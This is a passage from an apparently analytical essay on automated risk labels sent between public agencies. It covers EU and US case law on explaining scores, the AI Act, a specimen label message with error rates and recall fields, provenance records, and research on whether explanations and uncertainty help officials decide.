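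The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect someone. Article 22 allows them only where a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents, and only with safeguards. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If only the lender had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ this information. The lender might have owed it but could not have supplied it, because those who receive scores generally do not have it.

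In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union used this gap as a reason to read the law broadly. It held that a credit agency's calculation of a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on the score. A German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the case as the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

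The ruling did not settle OQ's dispute, because the German court still had to decide whether national law validly authorised SCHUFA's scoring, which it seriously doubted. The Court also mentioned only credit agencies in its answer. Its reasoning would fit a fraud score that one public office sends to another, but the GDPR does not apply to police investigating crimes, who fall under a separate EU directive.

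The condition that the recipient must draw strongly on the score could exclude many of the tools officials use. Caseworkers like those in Douglas County, who mostly explained away scores they disagreed with, would probably not meet it. An authority might also avoid the rule by having an official review every case. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 223 people judged hypothetical ways for a city to detect illegal holiday lets. They rated a combination of human and AI as more able and more benevolent than AI alone, while the type of model and the source of its data had no clear effect of their own. Adding a reviewer could therefore make a process look better to the people affected while weakening their right to have the score explained.

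### What the explanation has to contain

An Austrian case concerned how much the producer of an assessment must explain. A mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Yet the score Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested very good credit, and it told her only that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. In October 2019 a court ruled that this explanation was inadequate. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, declined to do so because it considered that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although the company had told CK nothing more since the ruling.

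CK went to court again, and the judges appointed an expert. The expert wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose CK's data, the formula, the value CK had received for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the company should also list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided that people such as CK have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in language plain enough for them to understand which data the company used and how. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The Court suggested telling a person how far different data would have changed the result. If the score that CK saw was not the one that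 led to the refusal, Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain the difference.

The Court's suggestion is in effect a counterfactual explanation, which on Freiesleben and colleagues' analysis can only reveal an error somewhere nearby. It is more useful alongside another right in Article 15, the right to see the data itself. If CK found a wrong address in her file and learned that the correct one would have changed the result, she would have strong grounds for reversal. But the company chooses which changes to describe, and it might describe a change of age instead. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR can support a right to what-if access and to information about conflicting models, but the Court did not go that far.

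The EU Court of Justice was firmer about trade secrets. A company that considers part of the explanation secret has to give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could no longer apply its law that, as a rule, denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a business secret. A judge may still withhold the material, and then the person has to trust that somebody competent has examined it.

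Less than two weeks later, the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to alert the trade body for financial service providers to the ruling. By then more than five years had passed since CK won an enforceable judgment about a €10 contract. Few people would persist that long, so the right is most useful if producers explain their scores without being sued.

### The EU AI Act

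The EU's 2024 AI Act puts duties on both the provider that develops a system and the deployer that uses it. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems, including many tools for judging eligibility for benefits or credit, to give deployers instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. The instructions must also help deployers interpret the output and, where appropriate, describe how well the system performs for particular groups.

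Article 26 requires deployers to follow these instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. With some exceptions for law enforcement, deployers must also tell people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. Article 86 lets a person significantly and adversely affected by a decision obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements. This right covers decisions that an official makes with a system's help, so adding a human reviewer does not remove it.

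A label that passes between agencies could still fall outside Article 86, which covers decisions "taken by the deployer". Suppose a national office runs a fraud model and sends only "high risk" to a town council, which stops a payment. The national office is the deployer, but the council made the decision, and it might not count as a deployer because it never used the system. A court could close this gap by treating the label as a decision, following the reasoning in the SCHUFA case.

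Many of these duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, credit and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

The postponement may not cover the right to an explanation. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal for the amendment would have delayed the part of the Act that contains Articles 13 and 26, along with the rules on which systems count as high-risk. It would not have delayed Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation and was due to apply from 2 August 2026. If the final text also left Article 86 out of the delay, people formally have the right already, but the rules defining the systems it covers do not apply until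 December 2027. An authority could therefore argue that nobody can use the right before then.

### Warnings in place of disclosure

American courts have faced the same problem without a general right to an explanation. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed the sentence of Eric Loomis, whom prosecutors had charged in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included bar charts from COMPAS, which rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison.

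Loomis argued that he could not test the accuracy of his COMPAS assessment because Northpointe treated the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records used in the assessment, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. At a hearing after the sentencing, the judge had said that he used COMPAS only as support and would have imposed the same sentence without it.

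With access to the answers, Loomis could have found a wrong entry in his criminal history, but he could not have shown whether correcting it would change his risk label from "high" to "medium".

The court did restrict how judges use COMPAS. They may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the determining factor in a sentence. A sentencing report that includes the score must also warn the judge that:

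- the maker keeps the weighting of factors and the calculation of scores secret;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin's population;
- its developers did not design it for sentencing.

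These warnings are useful and give a judge more information than the word "high" does. But they contain no error rates, so a judge who takes them seriously still does not know how far to discount the score. One judge might ignore the score and another might barely discount it. The warnings are also identical in every case, so they cannot help a defendant whose own record is wrong.

The justices themselves had trouble finding out how COMPAS worked. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that they had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers about it and got few answers. She also criticised the court's refusal to let Northpointe submit a brief. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts.

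### A court strikes down a secret model

Dutch judges were less tolerant of secrecy when they ruled against SyRI, the fraud detection system. Their ruling came before the end of the childcare benefits model. SyRI combined data from bodies such as municipalities, benefits agencies and the tax authority. The social affairs ministry analysed the data and sent the participating bodies "risk reports" on people who seemed worth investigating. Police and prosecutors could also ask for the reports.

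The Hague District Court (2020) learned during the case that the model gave points for each indicator, with more points for rarer ones, and that a total above a cut-off produced a potential hit. The government kept the indicators secret except for a few examples, such as a person with several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood who registers multiple vehicles within a short time. It did not explain what verifiable information linked these signs to fraud. People could ask whether the register held a risk report about them, but nobody had to tell them that it did, even after an investigation.

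In a defence similar to SCHUFA's, the government argued that a risk report did not always lead to an investigation and could not be the only basis for a penalty. The judges still found that a report significantly affected a person's private life, partly because the ministry could keep it for two years. They decided the case on the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, and left open whether issuing a report was an automated decision under the GDPR.

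The court accepted that fraud was a serious enough problem to justify combining data, but it ruled against the law because its use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" for such an intrusion on privacy. Human Rights Watch (2020) points out that people under suspicion could hardly challenge a decision to investigate them without knowing how the model worked. According to Privacy First, one of the organisations that brought the case, the government did not appeal.

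The claimants could win without seeing the model because they were challenging the law. The model's secrecy was their best argument, though it would have defeated an appeal against a single risk report. The judgment ended the use of SyRI but did not give anyone an explanation of the report about them. It also concerned one statute and the combined effect of its weaknesses, so it does not establish that every government must publish its risk models.

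### The case for secrecy

Authorities withhold how they assess people mainly to stop claimants from gaming the system, to protect suppliers' trade secrets, and to avoid alerting suspects to an investigation.

The United Kingdom's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to choose which requests for an advance on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, its staff should check for fraud. After a freedom of information request by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, the department released an internal fairness analysis. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that the analysis had found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department did not disclose which groups the system was more likely to select wrongly, arguing that fraudsters could use such details. It also stressed that a person always made the final decision.

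Gaming is a danger when people can change an indicator without changing the risk behind it. The Dutch benefits model gave weight to rents divisible by ten, and a fraudster who knew this could have claimed a rent of €751 instead of €750. The danger seems smaller for age or nationality, which an ordinary claimant cannot change, although a gang that applies under stolen identities could use knowledge of which groups the system rarely selects to choose whose identities to steal.

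That is a reason to withhold some details about a model, but not all of them. An authority can publish the share of flagged people who turn out to have done nothing wrong, or tell a claimant which overpayments it has on record for her, without helping a fraudster avoid the flag. Explanations of individual results are harder to judge, because somebody could collect hundreds of them and work out roughly how the model behaves. Freiesleben and colleagues' limit on the number of what-if queries would reduce this danger. An authority can also check some cases at random, so that nobody can be sure of avoiding a check by learning the indicators.

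Secrecy also harms the authority. If no claimant can find the false record behind a score, the office loses an easy way to discover errors in its data and keeps sending investigators to the wrong people.

A public body has more control over a supplier's trade secrets than it may suggest, because it can refuse to buy a tool unless the contract allows it to explain results to the people affected. This is harder when the product is already in use or the supplier has no competitors. In those cases, courts can examine the material privately, as the Court of Justice of the European Union required in CK's case. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that explaining results and answering new evidence could be expensive, but they question whether an organisation that cannot afford to support challenges should automate the decision at all.

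Protecting an investigation is a strong reason to delay disclosure, because a suspect who learns of a risk report too early can move money or destroy papers. That reason usually disappears once the investigation has ended, although a wider operation or an informant may still need protection. The SyRI law did not require the authorities to inform people even after an investigation had ended.

All three arguments mainly concern what the person under assessment may learn, and they give much less reason to withhold information from the official who decides. SyRI's rules treated the official and the person differently. Each risk report had to include an analysis with the relevant data, and everyone who received the report had to keep it confidential. A caseworker with that information can ask a claimant about a particular address or bank balance without revealing how many points it added to the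 score.

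## What can be sent with a label, and whether it helps

Keeping a model secret mainly protects it from the people it assesses, so its producer can usually send the deciding official more than the label. Which extra information is worth sending depends on what the label leaves out.

### A specimen message

Suppose a national benefits office runs a model that looks for undeclared earnings and sends its flags to town councils, which pay housing benefit. It has tested the model on 10,000 claims drawn at random, of which 200, or 2 per cent, involved undeclared earnings. The model flagged 160 of those 200, a sensitivity of 80 per cent, and 980 of the other 9,800, a false positive rate of 10 per cent. The office could then send a council this message about a flagged claimant:

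| Line | Text |
|---|---|
| Label | High risk of undeclared earnings. Date of issue: 2 November 2026. Purpose: choosing claims to check by telephone. |
| Probability | About 14 in 100 flagged claimants have undeclared earnings (95 per cent range: 12 to 16). |
| Error rates | The model flags 80 per cent of claimants with undeclared earnings and 10 per cent of those without. About 2 per cent of all claimants have them. Test: 10,000 random claims in this region, January to June 2026. |
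| Main inputs | Employer's wage report (August 2026); number of adults at the address (March 2024); two changes of address since 2023. |
| Model and threshold | Version 4.2. It flags the top 11.4 per cent of scores, which is as many claims as staff can check by telephone. |
| Expiry | 31 January 2027, or earlier if the claimant reports a change. |
| Contact | The review desk can correct a record, rerun the model and withdraw the label. |
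| Recall | Reference 4471. Register any onward copy with the review desk. If the desk withdraws the label, confirm receipt and reopen any decision that relied on it. |

If the label comes with the probability, a council officer will not take "high risk" to mean that the claimant is probably hiding earnings. The officer can also weigh the 14 per cent against the harm each kind of mistake does. Acting at 14 per cent makes sense only if a miss is more than six times as bad as a false alarm (0.86 / 0.14). That may be true if the action is a telephone call, which takes up ten minutes of an honest claimant's time, but it is very unlikely to be true if the action is stopping someone's rent money.

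The range of 12 to 16 shows how precisely the test measured the average for flagged claimants, and this claimant's own probability may lie outside it. If the model's scores are accurate as probabilities, the office could send the claimant's own score instead, which would restore the information that thresholding removed. The officer should then start from that score and not also apply the error rates, because doing both would count the model's evidence twice.

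The error rates help officers whose cases differ from the average. If a council's own random checks show that 5 per cent of self-employed claimants have undeclared earnings, an officer can multiply odds of 5:95 by the likelihood ratio of 8 to get 40:95, or about a 30 per cent chance that a flagged self-employed claimant has undeclared earnings. This assumes that the model makes mistakes about self-employed people at the same rates as about everyone else. Knowing where and when the model was tested helps the officer judge whether the figures apply at all.

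The list of inputs gives the officer context that Toeslagen's reviewers lacked. Here, it shows that the count of adults at the address is more than two years old. If the claimant's file records that an adult son has since moved out, the officer knows what to ask about. The officer also knows not to treat the wage report as fresh evidence against the claimant, because the model has already used it. The list cannot show whether correcting the old entry would change the label, so the officer needs the review desk to rerun the model.

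The version number identifies the test results that apply to the label. The threshold shows that staffing determined how many people the model flags, so an officer considering a step harsher than a telephone call knows that nobody chose the cut-off for that purpose.

An expiry date limits the damage from old data, even in copies the producer has lost track of, as long as the date stays on them. It would not have stopped the London boroughs that kept lists of people removed from the Gangs Matrix, since they had already ignored a correction.

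The inputs, expiry date and contact are specific to one claimant, unlike the warnings Wisconsin judges receive about COMPAS or the instructions the EU's AI Act will require.

### Decision provenance

Recalling a label requires knowing who has it. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2019) proposes a way to keep track. Scientists already use provenance methods to record where data came from, how they processed it and where it went, so that others can reproduce their results. The paper proposes extending such records across chains of organisations, much as a manufacturer tracks parts through its suppliers. Decision provenance covers everything that led up to a decision, as well as the decision's effects.

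An investigator can find where a mistake began by following such a record back from a stopped payment to label 4471, then to a score from version 4.2, and then to a register entry from March 2024. They can also find the people the mistake affected by following the record forward from the register entry to every score that used it, every label that resulted and every council that acted on one. Dutch officials could not do this forward search when they learned that Toeslagen's scores had reached other teams. Software can also act on the records automatically, for instance by rejecting data that has expired or come through an unreliable source.

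Singh and colleagues describe two ways to collect the records. Programmers can build logging into an application, but it will miss whatever they did not think to log. The underlying computer system can instead log every flow of data, which misses less but produces enormous files that few people can read. Neither method captures a telephone call between two officials, or an official's reasons, unless someone writes them down. An organisation may also be reluctant to keep records that could be evidence of its own liability, but a good record can clear an organisation that did nothing wrong.

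#### Recall notices

With these records, a producer can send a recall notice directly to everyone who holds the label. In the earlier example, a correction that agencies passed along the chain reached only 22 of 39 copies on average. If the producer wrote to all 39 holders, with the same 80 per cent chance of reaching each one, it would reach about 31. A second notice to those who had not confirmed receipt would bring the total to about 37. This works only if everyone who forwards the label registers the new copy, so the producer still could not recall an unregistered copy such as a screenshot on an officer's phone.

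When a label is withdrawn, recipients must also redo any work that relied on it, and they will be more willing to do so if they don't have to redo everything. *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) proposes recording which decisions and tasks depend on each fact, so that when a fact changes, only those need rechecking. In a small constructed test with AI agents, this "change provenance" reduced repeated tasks from 18 to 3, and the results were as up to date as when the agents repeated all 18. A council that had decided 300 claims could similarly reopen only the few that relied on a withdrawn label.

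### Longer chains of AI suppliers

The office that issues a label may now use a model that one company trained, another adapted and a third runs. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the final user may not hear about a risk. A supplier may keep the risk confidential, a supplier may not know it has created one, or the risk may appear only when several suppliers' parts work together. In the last case, no supplier could have warned the user, and the office can find the problem only by testing the finished system on its own cases. This is another reason to ask for error rates measured where the label will be used.

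Correcting a fault is also harder. A car maker can find a bad part and replace it, but *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI supply chains mostly lack this modularity. The paper distinguishes halting a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. A contact and a recall notice help with the first two, but neither compensates a family that has already been evicted.

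Explanations also get worse as they pass along a chain. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) studies this using the example of a hiring tool built from several companies' models. The last company cannot examine the earlier models, so it combines their makers' explanations with an explanation of its own model. When the explanations estimate how much each input affects the result, combining them means multiplying the effects at each step. If three companies each overstate the effect at their own step by 10 per cent, the final explanation overstates the total effect by about 33 per cent (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 ≈ 1.33).

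The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions, the possible error can grow exponentially with the length of the chain. In their simulations with small neural networks and artificial data, the combined explanations increasingly differed from those that someone with access to the whole chain would have computed. People who followed the combined explanations would have had to change more about themselves to get a different result. A benefits office that buys parts of its model should therefore be cautious about stating how much each input counted. A plain list of inputs and their dates avoids most of this problem.

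Language models need a fuller version line. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that each organisation in a chain can add its own prompts, often without the others knowing, so an organisation that notices a bias cannot tell whose prompt caused it. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) lists what to keep when a model's output determines the next step, including the model and version, the exact input, the settings, the estimated uncertainty, the decision rule and the resulting action. Much of this would be too detailed for a council officer, but the review desk would need it to repeat the assessment. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that organisations use shared identifiers, so that each can keep its own records and an investigator can still join them up.

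### Model cards and reason codes

Some of this information already has a standard form in the model card, a summary of a trained model that its developer publishes. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards in 2019. According to *MetaGAI* (2026), a card should cover the model's intended use, testing, performance and limitations. A good card could supply the specimen's error rates and version number. But the developer writes it for everyone who might use the model, so it cannot include the date of a claimant's wage report, the threshold a benefits office later chose or the councils that received the label.

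Many cards also give little detail about risks and limitations. Chae, Kim and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). All but two had a card, and 376 included some safety information. Much of this was general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", with no description of any test or observed failure. More popular models did not have better documentation. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found a similar pattern in 100 cards. Over 90 per cent described the model's architecture and how its developer had measured performance, but few discussed limitations or bias in depth.

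*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) reports much lower figures for automatically generated inventories of models on the same site. Technical limitations appeared in 17 per cent of them and a safety-risk assessment in 10 per cent. The difference probably arises because Chae and colleagues searched the text for keywords, while the information has to be in a particular field to count in an inventory.

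*Shaping Our Tools* (2020) explains that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected credit applicants to the key reasons for the decision. Lenders usually give these as reason codes, which are short standard phrases such as "too many recent applications". The codes show which inputs counted most against a particular applicant. They don't give the dates of those inputs, how often the model is wrong or how close the applicant came to the threshold. The codes go to the applicant, so an official who later relies on the same score may never see them.

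Keeping the list short is sensible because an explanation that covered all 500 inputs of a large model would not be useful. But *Shaping Our Tools* argues that even a good explanation is not enough and that systems should let people question and challenge the result. An applicant who receives a reason code but no contact knows what to dispute but not who to raise it with.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

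More information helps only if people use it to tell right outputs from wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice from an AI system and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Information that makes officials trust every label more would reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance, so a good test has to count the two separately.

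Explanations often raise people's confidence more than their accuracy. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians used a tool that let them inspect which facts had shaped its predictions. Their confidence in their decisions rose significantly, but their diagnostic accuracy did not. With so few doctors, the study could have missed a modest improvement. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports an earlier finding that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI system's answers without helping them tell which were correct.

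A wrong explanation can make a wrong output more convincing. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes research in which an incorrect highlighted image and an incorrect written explanation together misled people more effectively, a result it calls "double misdirection". When the image and the text contradicted each other, people were more likely to question the AI's decision. The research also found that explaining what caused an output helped people notice when the system was unreliable.

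*Beyond the Steeper Curve* similarly reports that explanations can help when they show where the model's reasoning differs from the person's own. This is a reason to send dated inputs, as the specimen does, rather than a fluent paragraph about why the claimant is suspicious. An officer can check "number of adults at the address (March 2024)" against the file, but may accept the paragraph just because it sounds right.

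### Whether stated uncertainty helps

People can accept a wrong prediction even when they are told how uncertain it is. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw images of blood cells along with a model's classification and an uncertainty score. When the classification was wrong, they agreed with it in 12 of 30 responses. Nobody classified the same cells without the scores, so it is unknown whether the scores prevented any mistakes.

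In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people who saw how uncertain a forecast was felt less confident in their decisions than people who saw only the forecast. Adding the forecast's past record, which is roughly what the specimen's error rates do, did not significantly change their confidence. Confidence had no significant relation to how well people did the task, so the drop did no evident harm. If MacKenzie is right that users of a technology tend to be surer of it than its makers, the message should make users a little less confident.

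#### Prediction sets

Instead of one answer and a probability, a model can give a set of possible answers with a guarantee that the right one is usually among them. The most common method is conformal prediction. Suppose a model identifies objects in photographs by dividing its confidence among the possible answers, and f(x)_y is the share it gives to answer y for photograph x. The producer runs the model on 99 photographs whose contents it knows and calculates 1 − f(x)_y for the correct answer each time. A high figure means that the model gave the correct answer little weight. For a 90 per cent guarantee, the producer puts the 99 figures in order and takes the 90th lowest, q. For a new photograph, the model then lists

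every answer y for which 1 − f(x)_y ≤ q.

If q is 0.7, the set contains every answer with a share of at least 0.3. The guarantee holds because the new photograph's figure is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the order, so it is among the lowest 90 at least nine times in ten. The guarantee requires the new photographs to be of the same kind as the old ones.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of conformal sets, which are lists of possible answers that get longer when the model is less certain. Volunteers recognised objects in awkward photographs, judged the emotion in online comments or classified names in sentences. Some had no help, some saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal set. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often. In all three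 tasks, people with conformal sets were more accurate than people with the three most likely answers, though they were not consistently faster than people without help. The varying length of the conformal sets seems to have helped.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) shows what can go wrong when the number of answers is fixed. On 122 questions where a model had low confidence, showing people its top two answers raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points overall. The gain was 17 points on the 46 questions the model had got right, but only 5 points, which could be chance, on the 76 it had got wrong. On those 76, people who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answer more often than not.

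In later trials, *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) found that prediction sets helped people more with some groups of cases than with others. Giving every group the same guarantee, as many researchers had proposed, widened this gap. Groups that are difficult for the model need longer sets to meet the guarantee, and long sets are less useful. The paper recommends making the sets equally long instead. An authority that did so would have to accept that the right answer was missing more often for the difficult groups.

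Prediction sets suit questions with many possible answers, such as a diagnosis, much better than they suit a yes-or-no risk label. Because only 2 per cent of claimants in the specimen have undeclared earnings, a model that answered "no" every time would meet a 95 per cent guarantee without finding any of them. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, note that the guarantee is an average over many cases, although people often take it to apply to the case in front of them. A set also does not show which of its answers is most likely. The specimen gives a probability because an officer can weigh it against the harm each mistake would do, and no rule like this exists for a set.

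#### What these tests leave open

Most of these trials used pictures, short texts or medical cases, and none tested a message like the specimen on officials who had received a label from another agency. A large experiment with professionals gives some reason to expect small effects. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) worked with a selective American university that showed its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant. They built two equally accurate models, which gave different scores to over 70 per cent of applicants, and randomly chose which model's score to show on each of 19,545 applications. Applicants whose officers saw the more favourable score were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted.

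That is reassuring for anyone worried about arbitrary differences between models. It also suggests that notes about a score would change little where officials have essays and recommendation letters to read and never use the score as a cut-off. A council officer depends much more on what comes with a label when the file contains little information and the label triggers a check.

### Workload and privacy

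Reading the specimen message for 1,140 flagged claims would take 38 hours at two minutes each. Telephone checks would take 380 hours at 20 minutes each, so the message adds about a tenth to the work. It could save more time than that if officers use it to drop weak cases or ask better questions, but they may also stop reading it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges who have limited capacity and respond less to a tool as it flags more cases as high risk. The paper assumes this effect rather than measuring it, but the effect is plausible enough to justify putting the probability and the contact near the top of the message.

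The producer has more work than the recipient. When an outcome is rare, measuring error rates takes many random checks. A sample of 1,000 claims would contain only about 20 with undeclared earnings, and if the model flagged 16 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 56 to 94 per cent. The 10,000 checks behind the specimen are a serious expense for a benefits office, though it could spread them over several years if the model and the claimants did not change much.

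Sending more information also exposes it to more people. A housing officer who reads the specimen learns about a claimant's wages and changes of address, and if someone forwards the message carelessly, as happened with the Gangs Matrix in Newham, strangers learn about them too. Singh and colleagues warn that provenance records can be sensitive. Even a list of recipients can reveal that the police are interested in someone. The office can reduce the risk by sending the type and date of each record without its contents, and by keeping the list of recipients at the review desk. An officer who needs the details can ask the desk for them, and the desk can record who asked. The error rates, the version and the expiry date don't need these precautions because they reveal almost nothing about the claimant.

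### Amnesty International's case for a ban

Sending more information with a label cannot change whom the model selects. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (June 2026) calls on states to prohibit risk profiling in policing, migration and social security, "regardless of human involvement in the final decision". It defines risk profiling as assessing how likely people are to break a law or rule. Drawing on 133 academic publications, it argues that human review does not solve the problem, for three reasons.

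The unequal treatment happens before a reviewer opens the file, because the authority has already treated the person as a suspect. Extra checks on a group also uncover more violations in that group, which can become training data for the next model. Finally, reviewers may defer to the software or lack the time to examine a case properly.

The first reason applies fully to the specimen. Even if the officer reads every line carefully, an honest claimant still has to explain herself because of her address and household. If the model mainly selects poor people, as Toeslagen's did, the careful officer will mainly call poor people.

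The third is less certain to help. Staff in Allegheny County set aside many wrong scores, and their decisions had a smaller racial gap than the tool alone would have produced. But review can also widen racial gaps. Lee and colleagues cite a study of bail in Kentucky, where judges received a recommended default that depended on a risk score. The judges overrode it in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

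Amnesty International proposes selecting people for checks at random instead, so that everyone has the same chance of being chosen. A Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism recommended the same in May 2026. Amnesty also wants simpler rules, more help with forms, and fraud investigations only where there is concrete evidence about the individual.

In the specimen, 1,140 telephone checks selected by the model find 160 people with undeclared earnings and trouble 980 who have none. The same number of random checks would find about 23 and trouble 1,117. Finding 160 at random would take 8,000 checks, 7,840 of them on honest claimants. Random selection therefore troubles more honest people for each case found, but it spreads the burden evenly, while a model may pick the same honest families year after year.

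Amnesty considers such comparisons too narrow. It argues that finding more cases does not show that fraud falls, and that a higher detection rate cannot justify treating marginalised groups differently. The first point is good, especially since Toeslagen's count of corrections included people who had merely failed to supply a document. But Amnesty goes too far in writing that a simple correlation shows "nothing meaningful" about whether someone is likely to break a rule, because a flag that raises the probability from 2 to 14 per cent is informative. The human rights argument does not depend on that claim, since a state can refuse to act on a generalisation even when it is accurate, as many states do with race.

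Supporters of these tools argue that they make decisions more consistent and direct scarce staff to where they are needed. Amnesty found little published evidence that they work. The best evidence that they help, the Colorado trial by Grimon and Mills, comes from child protection, which is not one of the three areas where Amnesty wants a ban. The difference matters because a child protection hotline has to decide which of the reports it has already received are urgent, and choosing at random would leave some children in danger. A benefits office checking claims for undeclared earnings can choose which ones to check at random and would lose mostly money by doing so.

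An office that gave up its model might rely on neighbours' tips and officials' hunches rather than random selection. Tips and hunches have their own biases and no measured error rate.

An office that keeps using its model still needs random checks, because it cannot fill in the label's error-rate line without them. If it does some every month, it also learns what the model misses and whether the flagged cases still justify the burden on honest claimants. A council that receives a label without an error rate has good reason to give the label little weight.
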